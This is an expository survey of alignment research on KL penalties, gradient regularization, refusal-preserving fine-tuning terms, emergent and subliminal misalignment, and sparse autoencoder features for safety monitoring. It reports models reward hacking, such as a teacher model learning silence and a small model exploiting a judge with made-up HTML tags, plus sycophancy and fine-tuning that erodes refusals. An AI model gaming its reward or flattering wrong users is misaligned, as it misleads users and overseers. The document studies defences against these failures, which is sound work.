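A KL penalty is most reassuring if the reference model would never do anything terrible. If the reference model gives an action zero probability, any policy with a finite KL divergence from it must do the same. But a language model learns by predicting what people write, and it gives some probability to things those people would never do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a capable model can exploit those probabilities.

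A small KL divergence from a model that imitates a trusted person doesn't imply a small divergence from the person, even if the imitation is good. Suppose the person never takes some action, and the reference model that imitates them gives it a probability of 0.1%. A new model identical to the reference model has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the person.

Their main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that considers every computable explanation of the behaviour it has seen and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. For any explanation of how people behave, there is another that predicts the same behaviour until some event first happens, and reward maximisation after that. If the extra instructions take n bits, the second explanation starts with at least 2⁻ⁿ times the weight of the first. Until the event happens, both make identical predictions, so no amount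 of data can distinguish them. Once it happens, a policy can switch to maximising reward, and its total KL penalty stays limited however long it continues. More training data helps only by making the simplest event that has never happened more complex, and that complexity grows extremely slowly.

No real system is such an imitator, so Cohen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a language model. They trained Mixtral-8x7B to play a teacher in a written conversation with a student, rewarding it for positive sentiment in the student's replies. A fixed penalty per token proved hard to tune. Either the model found a strategy that earned enough reward to outweigh the penalty, or the penalty was so strong that the model never learned. They therefore built a hard limit on total divergence into the network, set at 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

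With 20 nats of KL divergence, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then usually said nothing either, and the sentiment model gave an empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns. After that, the reference model predicted more silence, so staying silent added almost no further divergence. With 10 nats, the teacher was silent only part of the time. GPT-3.5-turbo judged the original model the better teacher in 89% of comparisons with the 20-nat version and 85% with the 10-nat version.

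A KL budget of 10 nats lets the trained model switch completely to a behaviour that the reference model produces with a probability of about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence. If they are right, the trained model was further from human behaviour than from the reference model, as their argument predicts. The evidence is three runs with the larger budget and four with the smaller, one of which they discarded because it had learned too little. These runs also don't test the theorem's claim that strategies with near-maximal reward are simple.

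*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) reaches a more favourable result for models that earn reward for agreeing with the majority of their own answers. Such a model could hack the reward by replacing its reasoning with trivial text that always leads to the same answer. The paper proves that the divergence from this hack grows in proportion to the length of the reasoning, assuming that the trivial text departs from the reference model at a constant fraction of positions. In the teacher experiment, by contrast, the departure added much divergence only at the start. A long hack produces a large divergence only if its text remains improbable under the reference model as the pattern continues.

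Cohen and colleagues propose a different reference model. It gives each action a probability no higher than the lowest probability given by any of its plausible explanations, and it requests human help when those explanations differ. In theory this restores the protection, but nobody yet has a practical way to build such a model.

### Penalising sharp peaks in the reward

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, replace the KL penalty with a term that doesn't use the reference model. They reason that hacks often sit on sharp peaks, where a small change in the response greatly changes the proxy reward but should hardly change the response's true quality. They therefore penalise the squared length of the reward's gradient with respect to the model's parameters, which favours flat regions.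 Each update estimates the effect of this penalty by computing the gradient, moving the parameters a tiny distance along it and computing the gradient again. A coefficient γ sets how strongly the difference between the two gradients affects the update.

The comparison used Qwen2.5 models. On AlpacaFarm, a test of general instruction following, the score is how often GPT-4.1-nano preferred the model's response to a reference response. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the score is the share of correct answers. The reward came from fixed rules in some GSM8K runs and from a small language model acting as a judge in others.

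| Task and model size | No extra term | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, 0.5B | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| AlpacaFarm, 1.5B | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| AlpacaFarm, 3B | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| GSM8K, rules, 0.5B | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| GSM8K, rules, 1.5B | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| GSM8K, judge, 0.5B | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| GSM8K, judge, 1.5B | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

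Gradient regularization did best in every comparison, but the last row is also good evidence for the KL penalty. The 1.5B model solved 37.5% of the problems before training. Training against the judge with no extra term cut this to 1.9%, while training with the KL penalty raised it to 55.5%. The KL penalty helped the 0.5B model much less in the same set-up, where that model learned to exploit the judge by adding superfluous brackets and made-up HTML tags.

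Some of the gap between the KL penalty and gradient regularization may come from the set-up. Ackermann and colleagues put the KL penalty in the loss, where Shah and colleagues found that neither K1 nor K3 gives the correct gradient. On GSM8K they took β and γ from earlier experiments without further tuning, so the KL penalty's poor result with rule-based rewards may reflect a bad β. They ran three seeds for the 0.5B models on GSM8K but report no spread for the 1.5B models. On AlpacaFarm they tuned both methods and, for the 1.5B model, repeated the whole process, including reward model training, three times. The KL penalty scored 25.1%, 27.6% and 38.5%, against 28.3%, 29.2% and 40.2% for gradient regularization. Gradient regularization scored higher each time, but by much less than either method's scores varied across the three repetitions.

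The new method also has a coefficient, γ, which Ackermann and colleagues found they had to tune when training on preferences, just as they had to tune β. In a single-seed test on summaries with Pythia 1B, another small model, values of γ from 0.0003 to 0.01 gave win rates of 48.7%, 58.4%, 55.5% and 47.6%. The win rate changed less sharply than in the Ultra-DPO experiment, but a poor choice of γ still lowered it by about ten percentage points. The theory behind the method assumes continuous actions, whereas a language model chooses discrete tokens, and it doesn't rule out a flat region where the proxy reward is wrong.

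The same paper examines reference resets, which keep the KL penalty but replace the reference model with the current model at regular intervals. Resets limit the speed of drift but not its total. If each round of training reaches its optimum, k rounds with coefficient β end at the same policy as one round with β/k. In the first example, where β = 1, the 1% hack rose to only 2.7% after one round, but it would reach 60% after five rounds and 99.6% after ten.

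Resets nevertheless did well in practice. On the summary task, judged by a gold reward model, Pythia 1B's win rate was 78.1% with resets and 62.2% with a tuned fixed penalty. Three of the four models improved, and the fourth was almost unchanged. Neither a smaller β nor one that shrank during training matched this result. Ackermann and colleagues think that the extra steps in each round move the model to flatter regions, where the proxy reward is more accurate.

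### Dropping the penalty, and reasons to keep it

Among open models from 2025, GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 were trained without a KL penalty and Kimi K2 was trained with one, according to Ackermann and colleagues. Developers drop the penalty mainly because reasoning models may need to move far from their starting point, and the penalty slows them down. Shah and colleagues report that the developers of DAPO also wanted to save memory, since a KL penalty requires the reference model's probabilities throughout training.

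These arguments are strongest when a program can check the answer. In Shah and colleagues' mathematics experiments, a smaller β gave better results, and on a code-reasoning task the runs with no penalty did best. Checking the answer leaves less room for reward hacking, so a penalty has less to prevent. With a learned reward model or a language-model judge, the AlpacaFarm and GSM8K results suggest that dropping the penalty without replacing it does more harm than good.

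Stability is another reason to keep a KL penalty. In large training runs, some machines generate text while others update the model, so the text often comes from a version that is several updates old. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B this way on Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target, with text up to 20 updates old. Runs without a KL term became unstable. A coefficient of only 0.005 stabilised them with K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss, but runs with K1 in the loss or K3 in the reward remained unstable at the same coefficient.

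## Which extra terms keep fine-tuning from eroding safe behaviour?

A KL penalty can prevent most of the damage that fine-tuning does to safe behaviour, but a penalty that strong often stops the model from learning its new task. Narrower terms, which protect a few words or a single direction, usually interfere less with learning, but they work only if the developer knows in advance what needs protecting.

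### Two kinds of damage

Fine-tuning can severely reduce a model's refusals. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small chat model, on 4,500 school maths problems and 500 harmful examples. Its rate of unsafe answers on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, rose from 7% to 94.5%. In *Guardrails in Logit Space*, training Llama-2-7B-chat on Alpaca, a general set of harmless instructions and answers, raised its rate of harmful responses from 0% to between 24% and 32%. But the effect depends on the data. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen only to sort news articles by topic, its HarmBench rate rose by just one percentage point.

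Fine-tuning can also spread bad behaviour to unrelated topics, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* trained the same Qwen model on 5,400 examples of subtly bad answers. After training on bad medical advice, about 20% of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned, compared with under 0.1% before. The rate was 26% after training on bad security advice and 4% after training on insecure code.

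A good extra term keeps bad behaviour from spreading beyond the training domain and still lets the model learn the task. The paper therefore also counts bad answers inside that domain. Bad medical advice is undesirable, but the count shows whether the model can still learn to say things its reference model would rarely say.

### Staying close to the reference model

The most common defence is a KL penalty:

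L = L_task + λ·KL_S(π, π_ref)

Here S is the set of texts on which the penalty compares the two models' next-token probabilities. A representation penalty compares internal activations instead:

L = L_task + λ·Σ_ℓ ‖h_ℓ − h_ℓ,ref‖²

where h_ℓ is the trained model's representation at layer ℓ and h_ℓ,ref is the reference model's.

The choice of S matters as much as that of λ. *In-Training Defenses* uses the fine-tuning data as S, so the KL penalty discourages the same answers that the task loss encourages. The table shows the share of misaligned answers for two of the four datasets, with one run per setting.

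| λ | Medical data: general questions | Medical data: medical questions | Code data: general questions | Code data: coding questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.8% | 51.7% | 4.0% | 51.6% |
| 0.01 | 15.4% | 53.4% | 1.1% | 52.5% |
| 0.03 | 10.3% | 52.5% | 0.5% | 50.2% |
| 0.1 | 1.6% | 35.8% | 0.4% | 25.7% |
| 0.3 | 0.0% | 6.6% | 0.0% | 7.5% |
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 5.7% |

On the code data, λ = 0.03 prevents most of the spread with almost no downside. On the medical data, the same coefficient prevents only half of it. Raising λ to 0.1 prevents over 90%, but the model then learns roughly a third less from the data. A provider that set one coefficient for all its customers would get very different results across datasets.

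A KL penalty can also hinder learning on harmless tasks. One test redefined the arithmetic operators, so that a plus sign might mean multiplication. Plain fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the three redefined versions, while a KL penalty with λ = 0.1 kept it at 0% or 1%. On questions in Faroese, a language rare in training data, the same penalty slightly improved the score. The reference model probably assigns high probability to the usual meaning of a plus sign and spreads its predictions much more widely in Faroese, so learning Faroese may require less divergence.

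LDIFS, the representation penalty in these experiments, had almost no effect. As λ rose from 0.01 to 1, the share of misaligned answers to general questions after medical training stayed between 20% and 22%. The penalty may have been too weak at every value tried, so this stability is not good evidence that the method is robust to the choice of λ.

A KL penalty on the task data can also fail to protect safe behaviour. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on harmless data with six training objectives, then attacked it with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round refusals. They conclude that KL regularisation substantially limits the growth of vulnerability in long training runs. But averaged over all run lengths and attacks, jailbreaks succeeded 11.5% of the time after maths training with the KL penalty and 8.5% after plain fine-tuning.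 On the other three datasets, the two rates differed by less than a percentage point. The paper's formula subtracts the KL term from the loss being minimised, which would reward drift, but this is probably a misprint.

### Protecting the words of a refusal

A KL penalty over the whole vocabulary constrains the probability of every token the model might use. Wang and colleagues apply the penalty to only 50 "safety tokens". To find them, they had a chat model answer harmful requests and compared its probability for each token with that of the same model before instruction and safety training. They chose the tokens whose probability had risen most on average, including "I", "cannot" and "but".

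These 50 tokens strongly affect whether a model refuses. In Qwen2.5-7B without chat training, harmful requests succeeded 33.5% of the time. Adding 5 to the tokens' logits (the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities) cut this to 0.5%, while blocking the tokens raised it to 41.5%. Doing the same to random tokens made little difference.

At each position in an answer, the penalty uses the target distribution

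q(v) = w(v)·p_ref(v) / Σ w(u)·p_ref(u)

where p_ref is the reference model's probability, w(v) is larger for tokens that safety training favoured more, and the sum runs over the 50 tokens. The penalty is the KL divergence from q to the trained model's distribution over the same tokens. This does more than preserve the reference model's behaviour. Suppose the reference model gives "I" a probability of 0.6 and "cannot" 0.2, with weights of 0.1 and 0.3. The weighted values are both 0.06, so the target gives the two words equal probability, and the penalty pushes the model towards "cannot" even if it still matches its reference exactly.

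Wang and colleagues added the parts of their method one at a time, training Qwen on news classification with 10% harmful data. StrongREJECT is another set of harmful requests.

| Version, each adding to the one above | Unsafe on StrongREJECT | Unsafe on HarmBench | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL over all tokens | 36.7% | 73.0% | 89.3% |
| KL over safety tokens only | 25.9% | 69.0% | 88.5% |
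| Weights on the safety tokens | 18.9% | 51.5% | 89.2% |
| Reference also reads the answer without the request | 6.7% | 10.5% | 88.7% |
| That correction fades after the first tokens | 5.8% | 13.5% | 89.1% |

Restricting the penalty to safety tokens helped, but correcting the reference model's predictions helped more. In a harmful training example, the reference model's input includes the request and the start of a compliant answer. Even a safe model is less likely to refuse after such a start, so its predictions are a poor guide. Wang and colleagues therefore mix in the reference model's predictions based on the answer so far, without the request. They didn't combine this correction with a KL penalty over all tokens, nor do they report tuning λ separately for that version, so the table doesn't show how much the restriction itself contributes.

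The penalty in *Guardrails in Logit Space* covers only a few words, such as "I" and "cannot", and squares the changes in their logits:

L = L_task + λ·(1/T)·Σ_t Σ_k (z_t,k − z_t,k,ref)²

Here T is the length of the text and z_t,k is the logit of safety token k at position t. With this term, Llama-2's rate of harmful responses after training on Alpaca was at most 3.4%, compared with at least 23.7% for plain fine-tuning. λ was chosen by validation, with larger values for risky datasets and smaller ones for harmless data. A company that fine-tunes models on customers' data may not know whether that data is risky.

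These terms are designed to preserve refusals. They have less to preserve when a model starts giving bad medical advice, because the reference model would also have answered the question instead of refusing.

### Removing the conflict from each step

Gradient projection changes the training step instead of adding a term to the loss, so it needs no λ. Let g_task be the gradient of the task loss and g_safe the gradient of a safety loss L_safe, measured on a set of safe examples. Subtracting the part of the task gradient that lies along the safety gradient gives

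g′ = g_task − (g_task·g_safe / ‖g_safe‖²)·g_safe

The dot product of g′ and g_safe is g_task·g_safe − g_task·g_safe = 0, so the two are at right angles. After a step of size η along −g′, the safety loss is

L_safe(θ − ηg′) = L_safe(θ) − η·g_safe·g′ + ½η²·g′ᵀHg′ + …

where H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the safety loss curves. The projection makes the term in η zero but leaves the term in η², so it protects the safety loss only to first order.

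Suppose a model has two parameters, x and y, and a safety loss of x² + y². At the point (1, 0), the loss is 1 and its gradient is (2, 0). If the task gradient is (−3, −4), an ordinary step of size 0.1 leads to (1.3, 0.4) and raises the safety loss to 1.85. Projection changes the task gradient to (0, −4), so a step of the same size leads to (1, 0.4) and raises the safety loss to only 1.16. Halving the step size cuts the rise from 0.16 to 0.04, but training needs twice as many steps to cover the same distance, so the total rise falls only by about half.

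The gradient of the safety loss is zero at a minimum, so there is nothing to project out. If the safety loss is the KL divergence from the starting model, training begins at such a minimum, and all the early damage comes from curvature. Optimisers such as Adam also rescale each component of the gradient separately, so a step may not be at right angles to the safety gradient even if the projected gradient g′ was.

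### Keeping weight updates apart

Other methods apply the same idea to the weights. They build on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a weight matrix W and learns a small correction, ΔW = BA. The matrix A has r rows, often between 8 and 64, so the correction depends on at most r directions in the input.

O-LoRA learns different tasks in orthogonal low-rank subspaces. For safety, a developer can train one correction on safe examples and another on the task. One way to keep them apart is to add

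λ·‖A_safe·A_taskᵀ‖²

to the loss. If this term is zero, every row of A_safe is at right angles to every row of A_task. An input made up only of directions in A_safe then gives A_task·x = 0, and the task correction leaves it unchanged. Real inputs usually contain directions from both matrices, so some interference remains.

Safe LoRA subtracts the weights of a model before alignment training from those of its chat version, then projects the task update onto the subspace defined by the difference. This keeps the update inside a supposed safety subspace, whereas O-LoRA keeps it out of one. Both methods assume that the subspace is specifically related to safety.

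Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested this assumption on five Llama and Qwen models with up to 7 billion parameters. They built a matrix U whose columns are the k directions in which alignment training had changed the weights most. The projection P = UUᵀ splits any later update Δ into a part inside the subspace spanned by these columns, PΔ, and a part outside it, (I − P)Δ.

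When they kept only the part inside the subspace, maths training improved maths ability more than it did with random directions, but harmful training also made the model more harmful. The subspace seems to contain directions that strongly affect behaviour in general. They then trained on a mixture of 80% maths and 20% harmful examples and kept only the part outside the subspace. Maths ability fell faster than when they removed random directions, while harmfulness fell at about the same rate.

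Ponkshe and colleagues also compared the main directions of different updates to test whether some other subspace separates safety from ability. If one did, alignment training and harmful training should overlap most, since they push safety in opposite directions. In the chat models, the largest overlap was instead between harmful training and maths training.

This is good evidence against methods that filter updates through a fixed, large subspace. It is weaker evidence against narrower interventions, because the overlap measure is based on the directions with the largest changes. A single refusal direction could exist and barely affect that measure.

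Safe LoRA's results elsewhere are consistent with this. Wang and colleagues found that on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct it kept the HarmBench rate at 9%, about the same as before fine-tuning. But maths accuracy also barely changed, at 72.9% compared with 73.4%, so the projection may have removed nearly everything the model had learned. On Qwen, after training on news articles or film reviews, Safe LoRA did no better on HarmBench than plain fine-tuning, at 95%.

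### A comparison with little safety data

Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues give the most direct comparison of these methods in *Selective Generalization*. They assume a developer has only a small set of safe examples, which is less than a quarter the size of the task data and doesn't cover every situation where bad behaviour might appear.

They compared seven approaches:

- mixing the safe examples into the training data, sometimes with extra weight;
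- a KL penalty on the safe examples;
- a squared-error penalty on the model's representations of those examples;
- gradient projection;
- Safe LoRA;
- O-LoRA;
- DPO on pairs of safe and unsafe answers, alongside the task training.

In the first setting, Azarbal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice, aiming for a model that would give bad advice on medical questions and behave well everywhere else. The safe data were about 300 helpful, honest and harmless answers. A language model scored each of the fine-tuned model's answers from 0 to 100, and scores below 80 counted as misaligned because the original model never scored lower.

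Mixing in the safe examples slightly reduced alignment on general questions. Giving those examples more weight improved alignment, but the model then learned less of the task. The KL penalty and DPO balanced alignment and task learning best, though neither removed the trade-off. Safe LoRA did worse than the other plotted methods, and O-LoRA did so badly that Azarbal and colleagues left it out of the plots. Results varied little between runs.

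Two differences between the KL penalty and the mixed data may explain why they gave different results on the same examples. Training on a written answer pulls the model towards that particular text, which may differ from what the model would have said, while the KL penalty starts at zero and only resists change. The KL penalty also uses more information per example because it compares the probabilities of every possible next token.

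Mixing in safe examples can work better with different data. In *In-Training Defenses*, adding about 270 varied harmless examples cut misaligned answers to general questions after training on bad medical advice from 19.8% to 4.4%. Choosing examples to which misaligned models assigned low probability, and leaving out refusals, cut the rate to 1.5% with no loss of learning on medical questions. This was better than the result with the paper's KL penalty, although that penalty was applied to the bad advice itself. Azarbal and colleagues also got better results with a more varied set of safe examples, so their 300 examples may have been an especially weak choice for mixing.

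The second setting tested sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user who is wrong. Azarbal and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to find greatest common divisors. In some examples the user asked for the answer, and in others the user proposed one and asked for confirmation. The proposed answers were always correct, so the training data never showed the model disagreeing with a user. The model got better at maths, including related problems absent from the data, but it also began to confirm wrong answers about maths, capital cities and medicine. The test used only questions that the model answered correctly when asked directly, to avoid counting ignorance as sycophancy.

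The safe examples showed an assistant correcting false claims about capital cities. Gradient projection gave the best combination of maths ability and resistance to sycophancy, and the KL and representation penalties also looked promising. Safe LoRA did poorly again, perhaps because the difference between a chat model and its base model captures refusal better than resistance to sycophancy. But with six seeds, the 95% confidence intervals were wide even for plain training on the task, so the ranking in this setting, including gradient projection's lead, is only suggestive.

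The subject of the safe examples also mattered, since only corrections about greatest common divisors prevented sycophancy on that topic. Azarbal and colleagues found a similar pattern in a toy task, where a model had learned to assign colours to points depending on an accompanying word. Training it to swap the colours when the word was about positive emotions reduced its accuracy on every other category of word to zero. Adding examples with one word from another category usually restored accuracy on that word and little else. With five words, accuracy often recovered on more words, but words about negative emotions remained the hardest to recover.

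### Penalising drift along one direction

A narrower penalty can avoid much of the downside if the developer knows which trait to prevent. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studies subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from training data that look harmless. A "teacher" model with a malicious system prompt writes sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers then gives malicious answers to ordinary questions, even when the researchers have removed visible traces of the prompt from the data.

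Their remedy, corridor regularization, measures drift towards the trait as

d = w·(s − s_ref)

where s lists the log-probabilities that the student gives to a fixed set of malicious and safe answers, and s_ref lists those of the starting model. To find the vector w, Liu and colleagues scored the answers with the starting model under malicious and neutral system prompts, and found the main direction that separated the two. The penalty is

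λ·[max(0, d − τ)² + max(0, −τ − d)²]

It is zero while drift stays between −τ and τ, the corridor, and grows with the square of the distance outside it.

Liu and colleagues compared this penalty with KL penalties of different strengths on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The table gives means and standard deviations over three seeds. Each run's misalignment rate comes from at most 160 answers, and task accuracy is accuracy on the number sequences.

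| Extra term | Misaligned answers | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% ± 2.4 | 99.9% |
| KL, λ = 0.5 | 26.3% ± 1.1 | 99.2% |
| KL, λ = 1 | 20.1% ± 3.8 | 96.4% |
| KL, λ = 1.5 | 13.6% ± 3.9 | 93.4% |
| KL, λ = 2 | 9.9% ± 5.2 | 91.1% |
| KL, λ = 5 | 3.6% ± 3.2 | 87.6% |
| Corridor, λ = 0.05 | 6.5% ± 5.3 | 99.9% |

The strongest KL penalty reduced misaligned answers the most, but it lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points. The corridor did not measurably lower accuracy. Liu and colleagues tried no KL coefficient between 2 and 5. Linear interpolation between the results at 2 and 5 suggests that matching the corridor's 6.5% would lower accuracy by about 11 points, so the corridor's advantage doesn't depend on the lack of tests between those coefficients.

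The corridor was also much less sensitive to λ. In a similar experiment, where the teacher had a hidden fondness for owls, the student named owls in 19.5% of its answers after plain training. With λ from 0.01 to 0.2, the corridor reduced this to between 1.6% and 2.0%. Learning number sequences probably requires little movement along the owl direction, so the two losses hardly conflict and their balance matters less. The KL penalty, by contrast, also resists the changes that the number task needs.

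The corridor penalty lowered task accuracy more on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, by 3.5 to 4.3 points in the animal experiments. It also had almost nothing to prevent there for four of the five animal preferences, which barely transferred to Llama even without it.

Liu and colleagues also tried projection. At each step, they predicted the value of d after the proposed update and removed just enough of the update to keep d inside the corridor. They avoided the problem with Adam by correcting the update after the optimiser had computed it, but the prediction is still accurate only to first order. Drift ended inside the corridor in all 30 runs, and preference rates fell in all four cases where plain training had clearly transferred the trait.

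### Knowing what to protect

The corridor has to constrain the right direction, or at least one built from questions on the right subject. In the owl experiment, constraining a random direction at right angles to the owl direction left the preference for owls at 13.0%, close to the 15.4% from plain training in that comparison. Constraining a direction built from the same questions with shuffled animal labels reduced it to 2.6%, nearly as low as the 2.0% with the correct labels. A developer may therefore need only questions about favourite animals, without knowing which animal the teacher prefers, but still has to suspect that the problem involves animals.

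When the subject is known, the method tolerates some variation. For owls, two sets of reworded questions worked as well as the original. But for dogs, different wordings did not yield a stable direction, and the preference still ended at 13.6% with the corridor, above the starting model's 10.3%. A combined penalty for owls and malicious answers controlled both traits when the teacher had both. Liu and colleagues leave open whether the approach can handle a large or unknown set of traits.

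Training may also produce the behaviour through a different mechanism. Liu and colleagues cite BLOCK-EM, which prevented emergent misalignment in short training runs by constraining selected internal features. In longer runs the misalignment came back, apparently through features that BLOCK-EM did not constrain. Liu and colleagues note that a model trained for longer might escape their corridor in the same way.

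## What do sparsity and orthogonality penalties do to the features researchers find inside a model?

Sparsity and orthogonality penalties partly determine which features researchers find. If a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is limited to too few features at once, it learns blends of concepts, and in toy models those blends reconstruct the data better than the true features do. Orthogonality penalties reduce some kinds of blending, but they also push apart related concepts.

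### Why safety work needs separate features

Researchers often use SAEs to find directions that a narrow penalty could protect. In *C²R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this kind of work essential for auditing a model's behaviour and verifying its safety properties before release.

Suppose a monitor tracks a "deception" feature. If the feature also responds to fiction, the monitor raises false alarms when the model writes fiction. If a narrower feature responds to some kinds of deception in its place, the monitor misses them. Blended features also cause problems for steering (changing a model's behaviour by strengthening or weakening a feature), because one change affects several concepts.

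### The training objective

An SAE's encoder computes feature strengths from the activation vector x, and its decoder combines the feature directions into the reconstruction x̂. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, write the loss as

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ_s·L_s + λ_p·L_p

L_s penalises active features, and L_p revives dead ones, meaning features that no longer activate on any text. A dead feature contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so it gets no gradient from the reconstruction error. One version of L_p trains the dead features to reconstruct whatever the active ones miss.

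The quantity researchers want to limit is the number of active features. That number changes in jumps, so it gives gradient descent no slope to follow. The classic substitute is the L1 penalty, the sum of the feature strengths. Suppose x consists of a single feature with true strength m, and the SAE has already learned its direction exactly. The best strength f minimises

(m − f)² + λf, which gives f = m − λ/2

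or zero if m is below λ/2. With λ = 1, a feature of strength 5 shrinks to 4.5 and loses 10% of its size. A feature of strength 0.6 shrinks to 0.1 and loses 83%, and anything weaker than 0.5 disappears. As *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out, shrinking lowers the loss even when the SAE has picked the right features.

The L1 penalty can also change which features the SAE learns. The early post *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?* argued that the penalty favours common combinations over the individual features that make them up. Suppose the vector for a token about labradors contains 3 units of a "dog" direction and 4 units of a perpendicular direction specific to labradors. Representing it with two separate features takes a total strength of 7. A single feature along their combination reconstructs the same vector with a strength of √(3²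 + 4²) = 5, which lowers the penalty.

In feature absorption, a "dog" feature does not activate on labradors because the "labrador" feature also represents "dog". The resulting gaps are hard to predict from the "dog" feature's apparent meaning. Jin and colleagues prove that an L1 penalty favours absorption whenever the reconstruction is equally good. A limit on the number of active features also favours it, because the merged feature takes up one place instead of two. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about pairs like this, where one concept occurs only alongside the other. An optimal sparse dictionary will not keep both as separate features, but absorption makes the pair stable by ensuring that the two features never activate together.

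### Setting L0 directly

A TopK SAE keeps the K strongest features for each token and sets the rest to zero. A BatchTopK SAE keeps the strongest b × K features across a batch of b tokens, so a complicated token can use more features than a simple one. Neither needs the term λ_s·L_s, and both avoid most of the shrinkage because they don't penalize a feature's size.

The researcher still has to choose K, which sets L0, the average number of active features, but K is easier to interpret than λ because a K of 50 means 50 active features in any model. JumpReLU SAEs, another common type, learn a separate activation threshold for each feature. They keep a sparsity coefficient, but in the version that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use, the penalty levels off as a feature activates more strongly, so it is closer to a count of active features than an L1 penalty is.

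Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that L0 has a correct value and that setting it too high or too low damages the features. Researchers have usually treated L0 as a free choice. They train SAEs at several values, plot L0 against reconstruction error, and prefer the method with the lowest curve.

### When the wrong features score better

The main toy model has 50 true features, each a direction in a 100-dimensional space and all perpendicular to one another. The most common feature is active in 34.5% of samples and the rarest in 5%. Random correlations make some pairs occur together more or less often than they would by chance. On average, 11 features are active in each sample, so the true L0 is 11.

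A BatchTopK SAE with L0 set to 11 learned the true features exactly. With L0 at 18, it learned many of them correctly but blended others. With L0 at 5, every learned feature was a blend, and the features that should have matched the most common concepts were especially distorted.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then built an SAE by hand from the true features and limited it to five active features. Its mean squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE, which had blended features. Training minimises this error, so it moves the SAE away from the true features.

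A smaller case from the proof shows why an SAE can learn a feature that mixes two others. Suppose features A and B both have strength 1. A occurs alone 40% of the time, both occur together 40% of the time, and the SAE can use only one feature at once. A feature that represents only A has no error when A is alone and an error of 1 when B is also present, for an average of 0.4. Mixing the directions of A and B in a ratio of 0.6 to 0.4 raises the error to 0.31 when A is alone but lowers it to 0.08 when both are present, which reduces the average to 0.15.

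They also prove that the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum if the limit sometimes excludes an active feature. To test this, they took a model with five features and a true L0 of 2, started an SAE from the correct features, and trained it with L0 at 1.8. The SAE moved away from the correct features. Features that tended to occur with another feature picked up a small amount of it, and those that tended to occur without it picked up a negative amount. A "French poetry" feature might therefore contain a small negative component of a "Harry Potter" feature. Uncorrelated features did not mix.

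The proof does not fully explain this pattern. It covers SAEs without bias terms, for which it predicts positive mixing between any two features that sometimes occur together, even uncorrelated ones. The SAEs in the experiments do have biases. A bias can supply the average contribution of a missing feature, so the SAE probably benefits from mixing features only to the extent that they are correlated.

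The usual plot of sparsity against reconstruction would hide the problem. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared trained SAEs with one whose features were fixed to the true ones, varying only how many could be active. The trained SAEs had lower reconstruction error whenever L0 was below 11, so a researcher choosing by reconstruction in that range would reject a method that had found the true features.

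An L0 that starts too high is easier to correct than one that starts too low. In one test, L0 started at 20, fell to 11 over the first 25,000 training steps, and stayed there for another 5,000. The SAE ended with the correct features. When L0 started at 2 and rose to 11 on the same schedule, many features were still wrong at the end. The blends that form at a low L0 seem to be a local minimum that training can't easily leave, so starting too high is safer.

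### Looking for the right L0 in a real model

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured blending indirectly, using the cosine similarity between decoder directions. This is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. If two otherwise perpendicular features each contain 0.3 of the same third feature, their similarity is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. In the toy model, the average absolute similarity across all pairs was lowest at the true L0.

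They then trained SAEs with 32,768 features on Gemma-2-2b, a small open model from Google. In layer 5, average similarity rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Across more than 100 tasks, simple classifiers were best at recognising concepts from a few SAE features at around the same L0. Llama-3.2-1b gave a similar result. For layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, they estimate that the right L0 is between 200 and 250. Most of the open-source SAEs they surveyed have an L0 below 100.

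This check is better at ruling out low L0 values than at finding the best one. In layer 5 of Gemma, similarity stayed almost flat over a wide range of L0 above 200. A single value also may not suit every feature. In layer 12, some features appeared purer at an L0 of 750 than at 200, while others appeared more blended. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried using similarity to adjust L0 automatically during training. This worked very well in toy models, but in language models it took a lot of tuning, including of the starting L0 and the size of each adjustment.

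JumpReLU SAEs were less sensitive to their sparsity setting. In the toy model, a wide range of sparsity coefficients gave an L0 close to 11, so a penalty with a poorly chosen coefficient could do better than a hard limit set to the wrong number. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) also found almost identical learning curves for sparsity coefficients of 0.01, 0.1 and 1. But similar learning curves are weak evidence that the SAEs learned the same features, let alone the right ones, because blends can also reconstruct activations well.

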